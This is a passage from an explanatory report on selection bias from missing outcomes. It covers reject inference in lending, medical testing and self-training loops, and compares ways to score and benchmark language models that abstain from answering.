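| Doubly robust estimator | not applicable | 11.7 points |
| Bayesian evaluation | 0.011 | 1.3 points |

Bayesian evaluation adds refused applicants to the test set. It draws a random outcome for each one, using the default probability from an existing scorecard, and measures how well the new scorecard does. It repeats this many times and averages the results.

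The doubly robust estimator, which did best in the simulations by Choe and colleagues, did worst here. Kozodoi and colleagues blame the difficulty of predicting losses from 2,409 features and the changes they had to make to the estimator to handle credit data.

They estimate that a lender could earn up to 5.67 cents more per dollar lent by using Bayesian evaluation to choose its acceptance rate, and up to 2.07 cents more by using bias-aware self-learning. They also estimate that Bayesian evaluation gains $29.27 per loan, but this doesn't match their other figures, since 5.67 cents per dollar on their average loan of $375 is about $21.

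Outcomes filled in by an old scorecard can improve an evaluation much more than they improve training. In the running example, fuzzy labels removed 9 of the 15 points of error from the estimated score, but they would leave a refitted logistic regression unchanged. The estimated score is an average, so the labels only have to be about right overall to improve it. Improving the model would take labels that show which of the withheld answers were right, and the old model can't provide them.

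Other tests that found a clear benefit also measured overall rates. In 2002, Ash and Meester used credit-bureau records to see how refused applicants for business leases had repaid other lenders. With reject inference, their estimates of the share of bad cases at each approval rate were considerably closer to the truth than without it. In *Garbage In, Garbage Out*, FICO describes a case study of its own proprietary method, in which it simulated a lender's decisions and then inferred the hidden outcomes. The inferred default rates were much closer to the actual rates than the rates among accepted applicants were.

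Bayesian evaluation can still favour a new scorecard that agrees with the old one, because the old one supplies the outcomes. In a simulation by Kozodoi and colleagues, the default rate among the safest applicants looked like 1% when they tested on accepted applicants, but it was 21%. Bayesian evaluation reduced the typical error from 20 percentage points to 9, which still leaves the lender with a seriously wrong figure.

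### Tests that choose the wrong correction

Most studies of reject inference have no random sample, so they test their corrections on accepted applicants. This can be misleading, as Kozodoi and colleagues showed in their 2019 study of the same lender's data. On accepted applicants, a model that labelled every rejected applicant a defaulter did slightly better than one that ignored them, with an AUROC of 0.733 against 0.730. On the random sample, it did much worse, with 0.680 against 0.801.

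They also ranked 28 versions of self-learning, and the ranking on accepted applicants had a correlation of −0.001 with the ranking on the random sample. With only 28 versions, the true correlation could be as high as about 0.4, but a lender could not have relied on the ranking on accepted applicants to choose a model. A measure based on which accepted applicants a corrected model would drop, and whether they had defaulted, did better, with a correlation of 0.41.

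The uncorrected model's AUROC was seven points lower on accepted applicants than on the random sample. The lender had already refused many of the people who were easiest to recognise as bad risks, and the rest were harder to rank. The model's Brier score, the average squared error of its predicted probabilities, was lower, and therefore better, on accepted applicants (0.183) than on the random sample (0.209). Selection can therefore make a model look worse at ranking cases but more accurate in its predicted probabilities. Abstention may likewise make a model's confidence look worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, because it removes the answers with the lowest confidence.

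Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026) found that judging methods by accuracy can also favor the wrong one. They used three credit datasets in which every applicant had a known outcome. They simulated a lender that approved the applicants its model predicted would repay, then retrained the model. They compared training only on accepted applicants, training on all applicants with their true outcomes, and five kinds of reject inference.

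Scarone (2026), in *Principled Bias Detection and Mitigation across the ML Data Lifecycle*, reports that simple extrapolation had the highest accuracy and recall in all six combinations of dataset and learning method, even though it only repeated the model's own predictions and used no refused applicant's true outcome. The strategy that used every true outcome was less accurate than training on accepted applicants alone.

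Scarone's explanation is that keeping a realistic variety of outcomes makes the learning task harder. That makes most sense if each strategy was scored on data that reflected its own selection or labels, in which case the result is little help in judging which model would make the best lending decisions. It is certainly not a reason to avoid learning true outcomes. *The Impact of Pseudo-Science in Financial Loans Risk Prediction*, an earlier paper (Scarone and Baeza-Yates, 2025), found that accuracy fell slightly in models trained on this kind of selected data, so a rise or fall in accuracy is a poor guide to the bias.

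Scarone suggests checking the share of defaulters in the training data instead. In one dataset, 22.0% of all applicants defaulted. After ten rounds of lending, the share in the training data was 17.1% with accepted applicants alone and 26.8% with extrapolation. Fuzzy labels and the Twins method kept the share about as close to 22.0% as the true outcomes did. Like any average, the share can be right even when a method labels the wrong people as defaulters.

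Scarone also tested exploration on the same dataset. Approving every applicant the model would refuse reduced accuracy by 1.5% but improved rejection quality by 16%, measured as the share of refused applicants who would have defaulted minus the share who would have repaid. Approving just 2% to 5% was enough to show how badly selection had distorted the data.

### How many cases are missing, and why

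Part of the disagreement about reject inference comes from differences between lenders. Kozodoi and colleagues simulated a lender whose scorecard chose which applicants to accept over 500 rounds, with 30% of applicants being good risks. Training only on accepted applicants raised the default rate among the safest applicants by about six percentage points. Bias-aware self-learning removed about a quarter of that increase, but it helped only when the lender accepted fewer than 20% of applicants. They expect it to help at higher acceptance rates when more applicants are good risks.

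This fits Crook and Banasik's finding that reweighting could help more at low acceptance rates. It also suggests that a model that answers 70% of questions may gain little from a training correction, while one that answers 10% may gain a good deal.

Kozodoi and colleagues then gave applicants a feature hidden from the scorecard and used it to override some of the scorecard's decisions. Without overrides, the Heckman model performed very badly. When the scorecard is accurate, acceptance and repayment are so closely related that the model can't easily separate them. The Heckman model outperformed bias-aware self-learning only when the hidden feature decided more than about 20% of applications. Monedo approved loans automatically, which may be why Heckman's correction added so little on its data.

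An abstaining model may have both problems at once, because its decision to answer can be closely related to its score and also depend on confidence that isn't recorded in the log.

A medical simulation shows how much a hidden reason for testing can matter for reweighting. Schubert and colleagues, who found that electrocardiogram models ranked untested patients worse than chance, recreated the problem with artificial patients. In 70% of those with the disease, the electrocardiogram contained no sign of it. Doctors also had a clue, such as symptoms, that was present in 90% of the patients whose disease the electrocardiogram missed and 10% of the others. The doctors tested 90% of the patients with this clue.

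| Training method | AUROC among untested patients |
|---|---|
| No weights | 0.378 |
| Weights based on the electrocardiogram alone | 0.378 |
| Weights based on the electrocardiogram and the doctors' clue | 0.638 |
| No weights, but trained only on detectable disease | 0.638 |

Weighting repaired the ranking when the record included the clue but made no difference otherwise. The remedy in the last row doesn't require knowing why doctors tested anyone, but it does require labels that distinguish detectable disease from the rest. It also gave less accurate probabilities than the full weights did.

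Schubert and colleagues could not repeat this test on real patients, because nobody had examined the untested patients' arteries. They cite a 2023 study by Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen, which found that testing a clinical model only on patients with known outcomes can give a substantially wrong estimate of how well it performs in the population doctors will use it on.

### Experts' guesses and market prices

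Some missing outcomes can never be revealed. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,497 patients who were unresponsive after a cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them, doctors limited life support or another fatal condition intervened, so nobody knows whether they would have regained consciousness. Three to five experts read a summary of each of these cases and estimated the patient's chance of recovery if treatment had continued.

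Shen and colleagues trained a neural network on only the 1,068 patients with known outcomes. They then trained a second version to also match the experts' estimates for the other patients.

| Training | AUROC, known outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes | Average difference from experts, unknown outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 41 points |
| Moderate weight on experts | 0.883 | 0.230 | 12 points |
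| Strong weight on experts | 0.884 | 0.407 | 5 points |

The three versions look the same by AUROC, but agreeing with the experts made the predicted probabilities much less accurate for patients with known outcomes. Of those patients, 68% recovered. A model that gave each of them a 68% chance of recovery would have had a Brier score of about 0.22, slightly better than even the moderate version's score.

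One explanation is that the experts' case summaries contained information missing from the model's short list of features, so experts could have good reason to expect different outcomes for two patients with the same listed features. Another is that the experts were too pessimistic, perhaps for the same reasons that led doctors to limit treatment. The data can't be used to tell which explanation is right, and Shen and colleagues treat the estimates as a record of what experts believe. Their study shows that a model's predictions for the missing cases can change completely without changing its results on a standard test, but it can't show which predictions are right.

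In financial markets, by contrast, the outcome of a declined case often exists anyway, because a token has a price whether or not a trader buys it. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (Kamat, 2026) followed the prices of newly launched cryptocurrency tokens that an automated trading system had rejected. The system made 2,997 rejections involving 457 tokens over nearly nine days.

Only 48.55% of the rejections had a matching price record, and the share ranged from 33% to 72% among the system's different reasons for rejecting a token. Kamat explained in a correction added in October 2026 that the tracker started late and missed the first 731 rejections. It also kept only one record per token, so a second rejection of the same token ended the follow-up of the first. The recovered outcomes therefore have a selection problem too, though a smaller one than the study set out to fix. The study didn't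 use the prices to test any correction for selection bias. The prices are also an imperfect measure of the outcome a trader wants, because buying a token can itself move the price.

### A matching test for language models

A developer can run a much cleaner test on a language model, using a set of questions with known answers. The model first answers or abstains as usual. The developer then obtains and grades the answers the model withheld, but applies each correction using only the information that a deployed system would have logged. Finally, the developer compares each estimate with the model's true score on all the questions.

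To test corrections for training, the developer could fine-tune three copies of the model: one on the visible answers, one on the visible answers with a correction, and one on all the answers. This comparison needs a larger reference set because the credit results suggest that the gains may be only a point or two, and with 1,000 questions the standard error of a 75% score is 1.4 points.

Repeating the test at several confidence thresholds would show whether corrections matter more when the model abstains more often. Running it with and without the model's confidence in the log would show how much worse the corrections work when the reason for abstaining is hidden. These tests would cost far less than Monedo's experiment, in which about 1,300 of the 1,967 randomly approved borrowers defaulted, because researchers would only need to generate and grade the withheld answers, without showing them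 to users.

Choe and colleagues ran the evaluation half of this test on image classifiers, comparing their estimates with the hidden predictions on CIFAR-100. Some language-model researchers have collected suitable data for other purposes. Terven and colleagues graded 8,000 unfiltered answers from Qwen3-14B to train a selector. Che and colleagues forced their model to answer questions it had stopped answering, to check whether it still had the knowledge. Researchers could adapt either approach by hiding the grades of the withheld answers and trying to recover the full score from the rest.

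If a separate filter blocks low-confidence answers, the hidden answers already exist and the developer only has to grade them. If the model itself replies "I don't know", the developer should ask again with several different instructions that require an answer, and check how much the results vary before using them as ground truth to judge a correction.

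## What repeated retraining on answered cases does

Developers usually retrain a model many times, and each version learns from the questions that the previous version answered. Repeated retraining can correct, preserve or spread a mistake.

### Why low estimates last longer than high ones

A greedy learner corrects overestimates but not underestimates. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect, because an animal burned by a hot stove can learn to avoid cold stoves too.

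Suppose a model would get 60% of history questions and 40% of law questions right, and answering is worthwhile at 50% or above. Each round has ten questions on each topic. The model answers everything in the first round, and afterwards answers a topic only while at least half of its past answers on it were right. By chance, it gets 4 of 10 history questions and 6 of 10 law questions right in the first round, so it drops history and keeps law. If it then gets 4 of 10 law questions right in each of the next two rounds, its record on law falls to 14 of 30, and it drops law too. Its estimate for law has moved from 60% to 47%, closer to the true 40%. Its estimate for history is still 40%, which is 20 points too low, and will stay there because the model no longer answers history questions.

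Now suppose the model covers many topics, half of them like history and half like law. The table shows what to expect on average.

| After round | History-like topics still answered | Law-like topics still answered | True accuracy on topics still answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 37% | 54% |
| 2 | 78% | 19% | 56% |
| 3 | 76% | 11% | 57% |

The retraining loop removes most of the topics the model is bad at, as the developer wants, and accuracy rises from 50% to 57%. But it also drops about a quarter of the topics worth answering, which the rising selective score does not show. Most of those losses come in the first round, when each estimate is based on only ten answers.

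The losses slow down because the model keeps its old feedback. If each version used only the latest round's feedback, every history-like topic still in use would face the same 17% risk of being dropped each round. After ten rounds, only 16% of those topics would be left.

Selection makes the overall score too high and the topic estimates too low on average. The model's accuracy on the topics it still answers is 57%, above its counterfactual score of 50%. But after three rounds, the average estimate is 57% for history-like topics and 36% for law-like ones, both below the true accuracy. This happens because the model stops answering topics with unlucky early results, so no new data corrects their low estimates, while topics with lucky results keep gaining data until their estimates are nearly right.

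Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, prove that this downward bias is general. They assume that a better record never makes the learner less likely to choose an option, and that an option's record doesn't affect which of the others the learner picks when it passes that option over. Every option's average is then too low in expectation, unless its results have no influence on how often the learner tries it. In their simplest case, a learner tries two options once each and then tries the better one again, with ties going to option 1. If the true success rates are μ₁ and μ₂, the bias for option 1 is

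−½ μ₁(1 − μ₁)μ₂

With rates of 60% and 40%, both options' averages are 4.8 points too low.

This can happen even if the learner only samples an option less often instead of abandoning it. In an example from *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024), a learner takes two measurements of something whose true average is zero. It takes ten more if their average is positive and only one more if it is negative. The final average is 0.14 standard deviations too low in expectation, and it is negative for 59% of learners. A model that answers fewer questions on topics where it looks weak would therefore have the same problem to a lesser degree.

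Denrell also shows that the bias changes sign if the learner takes more measurements when early results look bad. In either case, the bias disappears as measurements accumulate, so it lasts only where the learner stops or nearly stops sampling.

### Retraining a model that extrapolates

The history example keeps a separate record for each topic, but a trained model also applies what it learns from answered cases to unanswered ones. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, study repeated retraining of such a model. Performative prediction is the study of models that change the population they make predictions about, as when a lender's decisions affect applicants' finances. Earlier work showed that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if the lender sees every outcome and the population responds only mildly to changes in the model.

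Valdrighi and colleagues prove that retraining only on accepted cases can go as wrong as possible, even when the population never changes. In their example, every applicant would repay. A tenth of applicants have a feature x equal to 1, and for the rest x is −1. The model has one parameter, θ, which can take any value from 0 to some maximum B. It predicts repayment with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−θx))

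and the lender accepts anyone whose predicted probability is at least 50%.

If the lender saw every outcome, retraining would set θ to 0, because a higher value improves predictions for 10% of applicants and worsens them for the other 90%. With θ at 0, every prediction is 50%, so the lender accepts everyone. But if the lender starts with any θ above 0, it accepts only applicants with x = 1. They all repay, so retraining raises θ to B. If B is 5, the model gives the other 90% of applicants a 0.7% chance of repaying. The lender keeps rejecting them, and further retraining leaves θ at B.

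The example relies on a model too simple to describe the truth. The model has no constant term, so its predictions for the two groups must add up to 100%, and it can't predict that both will repay, as a more flexible model could. The proof therefore shows how badly retraining can fail, but it doesn't establish how often this happens.

### Training against the worst case

The remedy that Valdrighi and colleagues propose builds on the bounds of Chen, Li and Mao. For each rejected applicant, the lender sets a lower limit l and an upper limit u on the probability of repayment. Training uses the ordinary loss for accepted applicants. For each rejected applicant, it uses a smooth upper bound on the worst expected loss within those limits:

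ℓ₀ + log(e^(lΔ) + e^(uΔ))

Here ℓ₀ is the loss if the applicant defaults, and Δ is the loss if the applicant repays minus ℓ₀.

In the two-group example, with limits of 0 and 1, which require no assumptions, this objective sets θ to about 0.11 instead of B. The correct value is 0. The predicted chance of repayment for the larger group rises to 47%, which is still below the lender's threshold, so the lender continues to reject nine tenths of its applicants even though the model's parameter is nearly correct.

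The lender can narrow the limits by assuming, as Khan and colleagues do, that the chance of repayment changes by at most a fixed amount, L, for each unit of difference between applicants. Repeated retraining can help here, because the outcomes of applicants accepted in earlier rounds limit the possible chances of repayment for similar applicants whom the lender now rejects.

The model is guaranteed to end up near the stable model, but not necessarily to reach it. Suppose that retraining with every outcome visible would multiply the distance to the stable model by at most η in each round, where η is below 1. If the worst-case update is never more than κ away from the update with every outcome visible, the model ends up within κ / (1 − η) of the stable one. With η = 0.5, this bound is 2κ, or twice the largest possible error in a single round.

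The researchers tested this in a lending simulation based on FICO credit scores, with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds. An applicant's score rose if they were more likely than not to repay and fell otherwise. The training objective also penalised differences between the model's average scores for Black and white applicants. The researchers compared each method with a lender that saw every outcome.

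Of the methods that saw only accepted applicants' outcomes, worst-case training came closest to that lender's stable model. By the end, the limits on rejected applicants' chance of repaying averaged 16% and 24%. Training on accepted applicants from the last three rounds did almost no better than training on the latest round alone. The doubly robust estimator diverged, perhaps because a fixed threshold gives rejected applicants zero propensity of being accepted.

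| Value of L used in training | Loss | Distance from the stable model |
|---|---|---|
| 50% too low | 0.336 | 0.159 |
| Correct | 0.336 | 0.212 |
| 50% too high | 0.336 | 0.282 |

The loss was the same in all three cases, although the distance from the stable model's parameters varied considerably. In this simulation, then, getting closer to those parameters didn't necessarily improve predictions. When applicants' scores responded more strongly to the lender's decisions, a method that partly relied on the model's own predictions for the missing outcomes also matched the loss of the lender that saw everything.

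A lender with a fixed threshold can't learn L from accepted applicants alone. The researchers' estimate from 2,000 randomly accepted applicants was 0.287, compared with a true value of 0.15. The distance grew to 0.363, but the loss rose by only 0.001. A rough estimate was therefore good enough here, though getting it required accepting some applicants at random.

### A loop that labels the declined cases

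In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom (2026) tested retraining in a system that gets labels for the cases it declines, like the small device Gangrade and colleagues study. The models choose between options the user supplies and report a probability for each. The system acts on confident choices, aiming for at least 95% accuracy on them, and escalates the rest to a reviewer. Every escalated case gets a label, as does a random 5% of the accepted ones.

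Denrell's result suggests that overconfidence should persist longer than excessive caution here. The reviewer's labels will soon show when the model is too cautious about some kind of case, but only one case in twenty gets checked when it is too confident.

Brom ran streams of 9,000 user requests with a change partway through. In one set new topics appeared, in another the language switched from Portuguese to English, and in a third two pairs of labels swapped meanings. The language switch hardly affected the model's accuracy on accepted cases. A wrong automatic decision cost 10 and each human review cost 1. The table gives the average cost per case, followed by the share of 500-case windows after the change in which accuracy on accepted cases was below 95%.

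| Method | New topics | New language | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.920 / 94% | 0.427 / 3% | 0.883 / 96% |
| Retrain every 3,000 cases | 0.720 / 83% | 0.466 / 26% | 0.806 / 62% |
| Retrain when the audit shows a problem | 0.764 / 86% | 0.402 / 0% | 0.825 / 93% |
| Reset only the threshold in every window | 0.668 / 37% | 0.413 / 0% | 0.773 / 21% |

Scheduled retraining was better than no retraining when the change had damaged the model, but worse when it hadn't. After the harmless change of language, scheduled retraining missed the accuracy target in 26% of windows, compared with 3% without retraining. Retraining only when the audit showed a problem avoided this harm but reacted slowly to real problems, because the audit supplied only about 25 labels per window. The median first retraining under this approach came 1,924 cases after new topics appeared and 2,792 cases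 after labels were swapped.

Resetting the threshold without retraining worked best after both damaging changes, but it required many more reviews than retraining in response to the audit. Per 1,000 cases, it used 302 labels compared with 110 for new topics, and 572 compared with 133 for swapped labels.

Brom traced much of the trouble with audit-triggered retraining to the next step, when the system chose a new confidence threshold from recent labels. If the system accepts 400 of 500 cases and escalates 100, the reviewer labels all 100 escalated cases but audits only about 20 of the accepted ones. Escalated cases then make up 83% of the labels but only 20% of the traffic. Weighting each audited case by 20, the inverse of its chance of being labeled, restores the right proportions.

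With swapped labels, this weighting reduced the share of below-target windows by 17.9 percentage points and also lowered the cost. It made no detectable difference with new topics, where the system had been choosing its threshold on cases it had just used to train the model. Choosing the threshold on held-out cases instead reduced the share of below-target windows by 9.2 points.

When Brom combined both repairs with a stricter way of choosing the threshold, the improvement remained for new topics but disappeared for swapped labels. The held-out sample may have been too small once the weights made a few cases count for so much. These were exploratory tests, designed after the main results were known.

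### Language models trained on their own right answers

Several methods fine-tune a language model in rounds on its own output. The model attempts each training question several times, a checker discards the wrong answers, and the developer trains the next version on the rest. This process filters by correctness rather than abstention, but it also removes most of the answers to hard questions.

Suppose half of a model's questions are easy and half are hard, and the model is right 90% of the time on the easy ones and 10% of the time on the hard ones. If it attempts each question eight times, it produces on average 7.2 usable solutions per easy question and 0.8 per hard one. Hard questions therefore make up only a tenth of the new training data.

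Ding, Xi and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling*, observed this narrowing in four open models trained on mathematics problems. Compared with the original data, the models' own solutions tended to be shorter, and a smaller share of them were for difficult problems. Over successive rounds, solutions to difficult problems almost disappeared. With enough attempts per question, accuracy rose most in the first round and stopped improving after the third. With only one or two attempts, three of the models became worse than after training on the original solutions.

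The researchers then added a reference solution for every question the model had failed in all its attempts. This improved results across the models and numbers of attempts they tried, which suggests that progress had stopped partly because the hard questions were missing.

Abstention could narrow the data further. In these experiments, the model tried every question again in each round, so one lucky attempt could bring a hard question back into the training data, but a model that abstains on the question makes no such attempt. However, a model that can abstain may still answer questions it often gets wrong, and its developer may keep the wrong answers and learn from them.

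A developer can detect narrowing by having each version of the model answer the same questions several times and grading every answer. *Progress or Regress?* (2024) calls the share of right answers "correct answer coverage" and suggests that it may influence how much further rounds help. If the model has to answer every question, this share estimates its counterfactual score, so it can reveal a loss even when the selective score is rising.

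### What can break the cycle

In the history example, the model's record of 4 right out of 10 would recover with about ten more answers, since 6 right would bring it to 10 out of 20. Those answers might come by accident. Denrell mentions a firm that prefers graduates of one university but hires some from another when it can't fill its places. Similarly, users might start asking easier history questions that the model is confident enough to answer, though its results on those would overstate how well it does on history in general. Users who keep getting "I don't know" may instead stop asking about history.

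Random answers are more dependable. If the model answered one history question per round after dropping the topic, it would collect ten answers in ten rounds, about four of them wrong. It could limit this to topics near its threshold. Of the history-like topics dropped after the first round, 93% had 3 or 4 right answers out of 10, so giving topics with those records another chance would reach nearly all the ones the model had wrongly dropped. But 47% of law-like topics would have the same records and would also get another chance.

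Denrell and March find that slower or less precise adaptation also reduces the bias against options that start badly, but means staying longer with options that really are bad. In the example, a model that waited for 20 answers before judging a topic would drop 13% of history-like topics, instead of the 22% it drops by judging after 10 and again after 20. But it would answer 10 more questions on every law-like topic, including the 63% it would otherwise have dropped after the first 10.

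A model can also recover a topic by generalizing from similar topics that it still answers, but only if what it learns from them also holds for the withheld cases. In the two-group lending example it didn't hold, and generalizing caused the harm.

Labels from outside the loop don't depend on such luck. Amin, Babakniya and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Collapse*, analyse a procedure that keeps a language model's right answers and sends the questions it failed to an outside labeller. The labeller can be poor. It only has to give a right answer to some fixed share β of any set of questions it receives, and it may succeed only on the easiest of them. They prove that, with enough attempts per question, the model's error rate on the training questions falls to ε or below once the number of rounds reaches

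log(2/ε)/β + 2α/(βε) + 1

where α is the total weight given to the outside labels in each round. If the labeller is right 10% of the time and the developer wants an error rate of 5%, setting α to 0.05 gives a bound of 58 rounds.

In the proof, sending the labeller only the failed questions helps because that set shrinks every round, so the labeller's few right answers fall on questions the model still can't answer. Amin and colleagues also found in experiments that concentrating labels on the hardest questions improved performance.

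The guarantee assumes that the model can fit its training data perfectly and that a checker can always recognise a right answer. These assumptions are most plausible for code and arithmetic. The guarantee also covers only questions in the training set, so a developer who builds that set from answered cases has to add the withheld questions for the guarantee to cover them.

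## Which score to report for a model that abstains

A rising selective score can hide the fact that a model has stopped answering questions on topics worth answering, as it did in the history and law example, but no other single score suits every purpose either. Researchers disagree over how to handle missing feedback partly because they are trying to measure different things.

### Four measures

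As before, A is 1 when the model answers, and S is 1 when its answer is right or, if it abstains, would have been right.

The selective score, E(S | A = 1), describes the answers that users receive. Reported with coverage, P(A = 1), it suits someone who has another way to handle the remaining cases, such as a hospital whose radiologists read every scan the model abstains on. But a model can raise its selective score by abstaining more. *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection*, by Condessa, Bioucas-Dias and Kovačević (2015), points out that a rule can reach 100% by withholding every wrong answer along with many right ones.

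The counterfactual score, E(S), suits someone who may end up using the hidden answers. Choe and colleagues give the example of a safety-critical system that falls back on these answers when something fails. The score doesn't depend on how often a model abstains, so it allows a fair comparison between models that abstain at different rates. For the same reason, it can't show whether a model abstains on the right cases.

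A utility score uses the same rewards as training with abstention, 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −λ for a wrong answer:

E[A × (S − λ(1 − S))]

A cost function suits anyone who can say how much harm an error does. Condessa and colleagues call it the ideal measure when one is available, but add that designing one for every problem may not be feasible.

For those cases they propose classification quality, which counts a decision as correct if the model gives a right answer or withholds a wrong one:

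Q = E[A × S + (1 − A)(1 − S)]

*Robust hyperspectral image classification with rejection fields*, a 2015 paper on satellite and aerial imaging, gives a simple interpretation of Q. A model with a Q of 81% makes as many correct decisions as one that never abstains and is right 81% of the time.

The table shows all four measures for the model in the running example under three abstention rules. The utility scores are totals over the 1,000 questions.

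| Measure | Answer everything | Current rule | Answer only easy questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective score (coverage) | 75% (100%) | 90% (70%) | 95% (60%) |
| Counterfactual score | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Utility, λ = 0.5 | 625 | 595 | 555 |
| Utility, λ = 1 | 500 | 560 | 540 |
| Utility, λ = 3 | 0 | 420 | 480 |
| Classification quality | 75% | 81% | 79% |

Each rule comes first on at least one measure. Condessa and colleagues identify three situations in which one rule beats another whatever an error costs:

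- Both withhold equally many answers, and one gives more right answers.
- Both give equally many right answers, and one withholds more.
- Both give equally many wrong answers, and one withholds fewer.

No two rules in the table meet any of these conditions, so the choice between them depends on λ.

### What classification quality rewards

Classification quality seems to avoid choosing a λ, but it contains one. Rearranging the formula gives

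Q = (utility per question with λ = 1) + 1 − E(S)

In the running example, this is 0.56 + 1 − 0.75 = 0.81. For any one model, E(S) is the same under every abstention rule, so Q ranks the rules in the same order as a utility score with λ = 1. A developer who thinks an error does three times as much harm as a right answer does good shouldn't use Q to choose a threshold.

When models are compared, the last part of the formula gives extra credit for a low counterfactual score. Suppose a second model has the same log, with 630 right answers, 70 wrong ones and 300 abstentions, but would have got every withheld question wrong. Its Q is 93%, compared with 81% for the first model, while its counterfactual score is 63%, compared with 75%. The second model is better at abstaining when its answer would be wrong, but the first would get more questions right if both had to answer them all. Choe and colleagues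 accept that Q is relevant to training an abstention rule, but object to using it where someone may still use the hidden answers, because Q rewards a model when those answers are wrong.

Condessa and colleagues also define rejection quality, which measures only how well the model picks the answers to withhold. It is the ratio of wrong to right answers among the withheld cases, divided by the same ratio among all cases. In the running example, this is (180/120) / (250/750), or 4.5. A model that abstained at random would score about 1.

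### When forcing an answer is better

If each wrong answer is penalized by λ, the current rule scores 630 − 70λ, and the same model forced to answer everything scores 750 − 250λ. The two are equal at λ = 2/3. Below that, forcing an answer is better because the 120 extra right answers add more to the score than the 180 extra wrong ones subtract. Above it, the model should keep its option to abstain.

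Only the second score depends on the missing outcomes. A customer who has chosen a λ and wants to know how useful the model is as it stands therefore doesn't need to correct for selection bias, but a developer deciding whether the model abstains too much does. With λ = 1, the worst-case bounds on the forced score are 260 and 860. The current rule scores 560, which is between them, so the bounds don't show whether the model abstains too much.

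A biased estimate could lead a developer to choose the wrong rule. Reweighting gave a counterfactual score of 81%, which implies a forced score of 810 − 190 = 620. A developer who trusted that figure would remove the option to abstain, and the true score would fall from 560 to 500. The reweighted estimate moves the λ at which the two rules score equally from 2/3 to 1.5, so it leads to the wrong choice for any λ between those values.

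### Comparing two models

Suppose a second model answers all 1,000 questions and gets 96% of the easy ones and 65% of the hard ones right. It is better than the abstaining model on both kinds, but its selective score is 84%, while the abstaining model's is 90%. The abstaining model scores higher because only a seventh of the questions it answered were hard, compared with two fifths for the second model.

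An evaluator can remove this difference by comparing the models only on the 700 questions that both answered. If the rival answers its usual 65% of the 100 hard questions in this set correctly, it gets about 641 of the 700 right, or 92%, and correctly comes out ahead.

But the abstaining model answered those 100 hard questions because it was confident about them. A different rival might be exactly as accurate as the abstaining model would be if forced to answer, with 95% right on easy questions and 45% on hard ones. If the two models' strengths on hard questions are unrelated, those 100 are no easier for the rival than other hard questions, so it gets about 45 of them right while the abstaining model gets 60. On the shared questions, the abstaining model then scores 90% and the rival 88%, although both have a counterfactual score of 75%.

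When both models abstain, each has this advantage on some questions, and the two advantages may roughly cancel out if the models are equally selective. Even then, the comparison ignores questions that only one model answered, so a model that correctly answers 100 questions the other skipped gets no credit for them. Adding a third model also shrinks the set of questions that every model answered, which can change which of the first two scores higher.

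A utility score doesn't require a shared set of answered questions, because every model gets a score on every question, including 0 for an abstention. To compare what the models know, an evaluator still needs the answers they withheld, or an estimate of how good those answers are.

### The case for stating the penalty

Most benchmarks for language models give 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, which is a utility score with λ = 0. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is a main reason models keep making confident errors. Under this grading, as in training for accuracy alone, abstaining never scores better than guessing. The paper compares two models with the same knowledge, one that abstains when it is unsure and one that always guesses. The model that always guesses gets the higher score, which in the running example is 750 against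 630.

They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which admitting ignorance may score lower than a fair answer containing false claims. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) criticizes four other widely used tests for the same reason. It notes that the incentive to guess is strongest in multiple-choice tests, where even a blind guess has a positive expected score. On a question with four options, the penalty λ for a wrong answer has to be above 1/3 before blind guessing loses points on average.

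Kalai and colleagues doubt a few extra tests for false claims will help much while the main benchmarks reward guessing. They want the main benchmarks to state a confidence target t in the prompt. The model should answer only if its confidence is above t, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, which makes t the same as Chow's threshold. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 3, though the paper misprints it as 2. They point out that some school and university entrance exams have used similar penalties and explained them in the instructions.

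Stating the target matters because a model that isn't given the penalty can't do best under every penalty unless it is always right. In the running example, answering everything is best when λ is below 2/3, the current rule is best from 2/3 to 1.5, and answering only the easy questions is best from 1.5 to 19. A model can switch between these rules if the prompt states the penalty. Otherwise, its rank depends partly on whether the rule it uses happens to suit the evaluator's penalty. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal penalty would reflect the real harm of an error, but consider this impractical because the harm differs between applications and users. They would accept somewhat arbitrary targets, or even random ones, as long as the prompt states them.

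An evaluator can also ask the same questions with several confidence targets and see whether the model's errors and abstentions change as they should. Kalai and colleagues call a model that passes this test behaviourally calibrated. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) tests open models with targets of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. A model that withholds the same 300 answers at all three targets isn't following the stated rule. The models that Mohamadi and colleagues tested hardly abstained when told the penalty, so stating the penalty may have little effect without training.

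The proposal also treats all errors as equally bad. Kalai and colleagues say that sorting responses into right, wrong and "I don't know" is incomplete. A model can hedge, leave out a doubtful detail or ask what the user meant.

### Benchmarks that count abstentions

SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI released in 2024, sorts responses into correct, incorrect and not attempted. Its F-score is the harmonic mean of two shares: right answers among all questions, and right answers among attempted questions. This works out as

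F = 2 × right / (right + wrong + all questions)

The F-score can reward guessing, even though it appears to balance knowledge and caution. An extra answer raises the score whenever its chance of being right is above half the current F-score, so the threshold for answering is never above 50%. In the running example, the F-score rises from 74% under the current rule to 75% when the model is forced to answer everything, although 60% of the extra answers are wrong.

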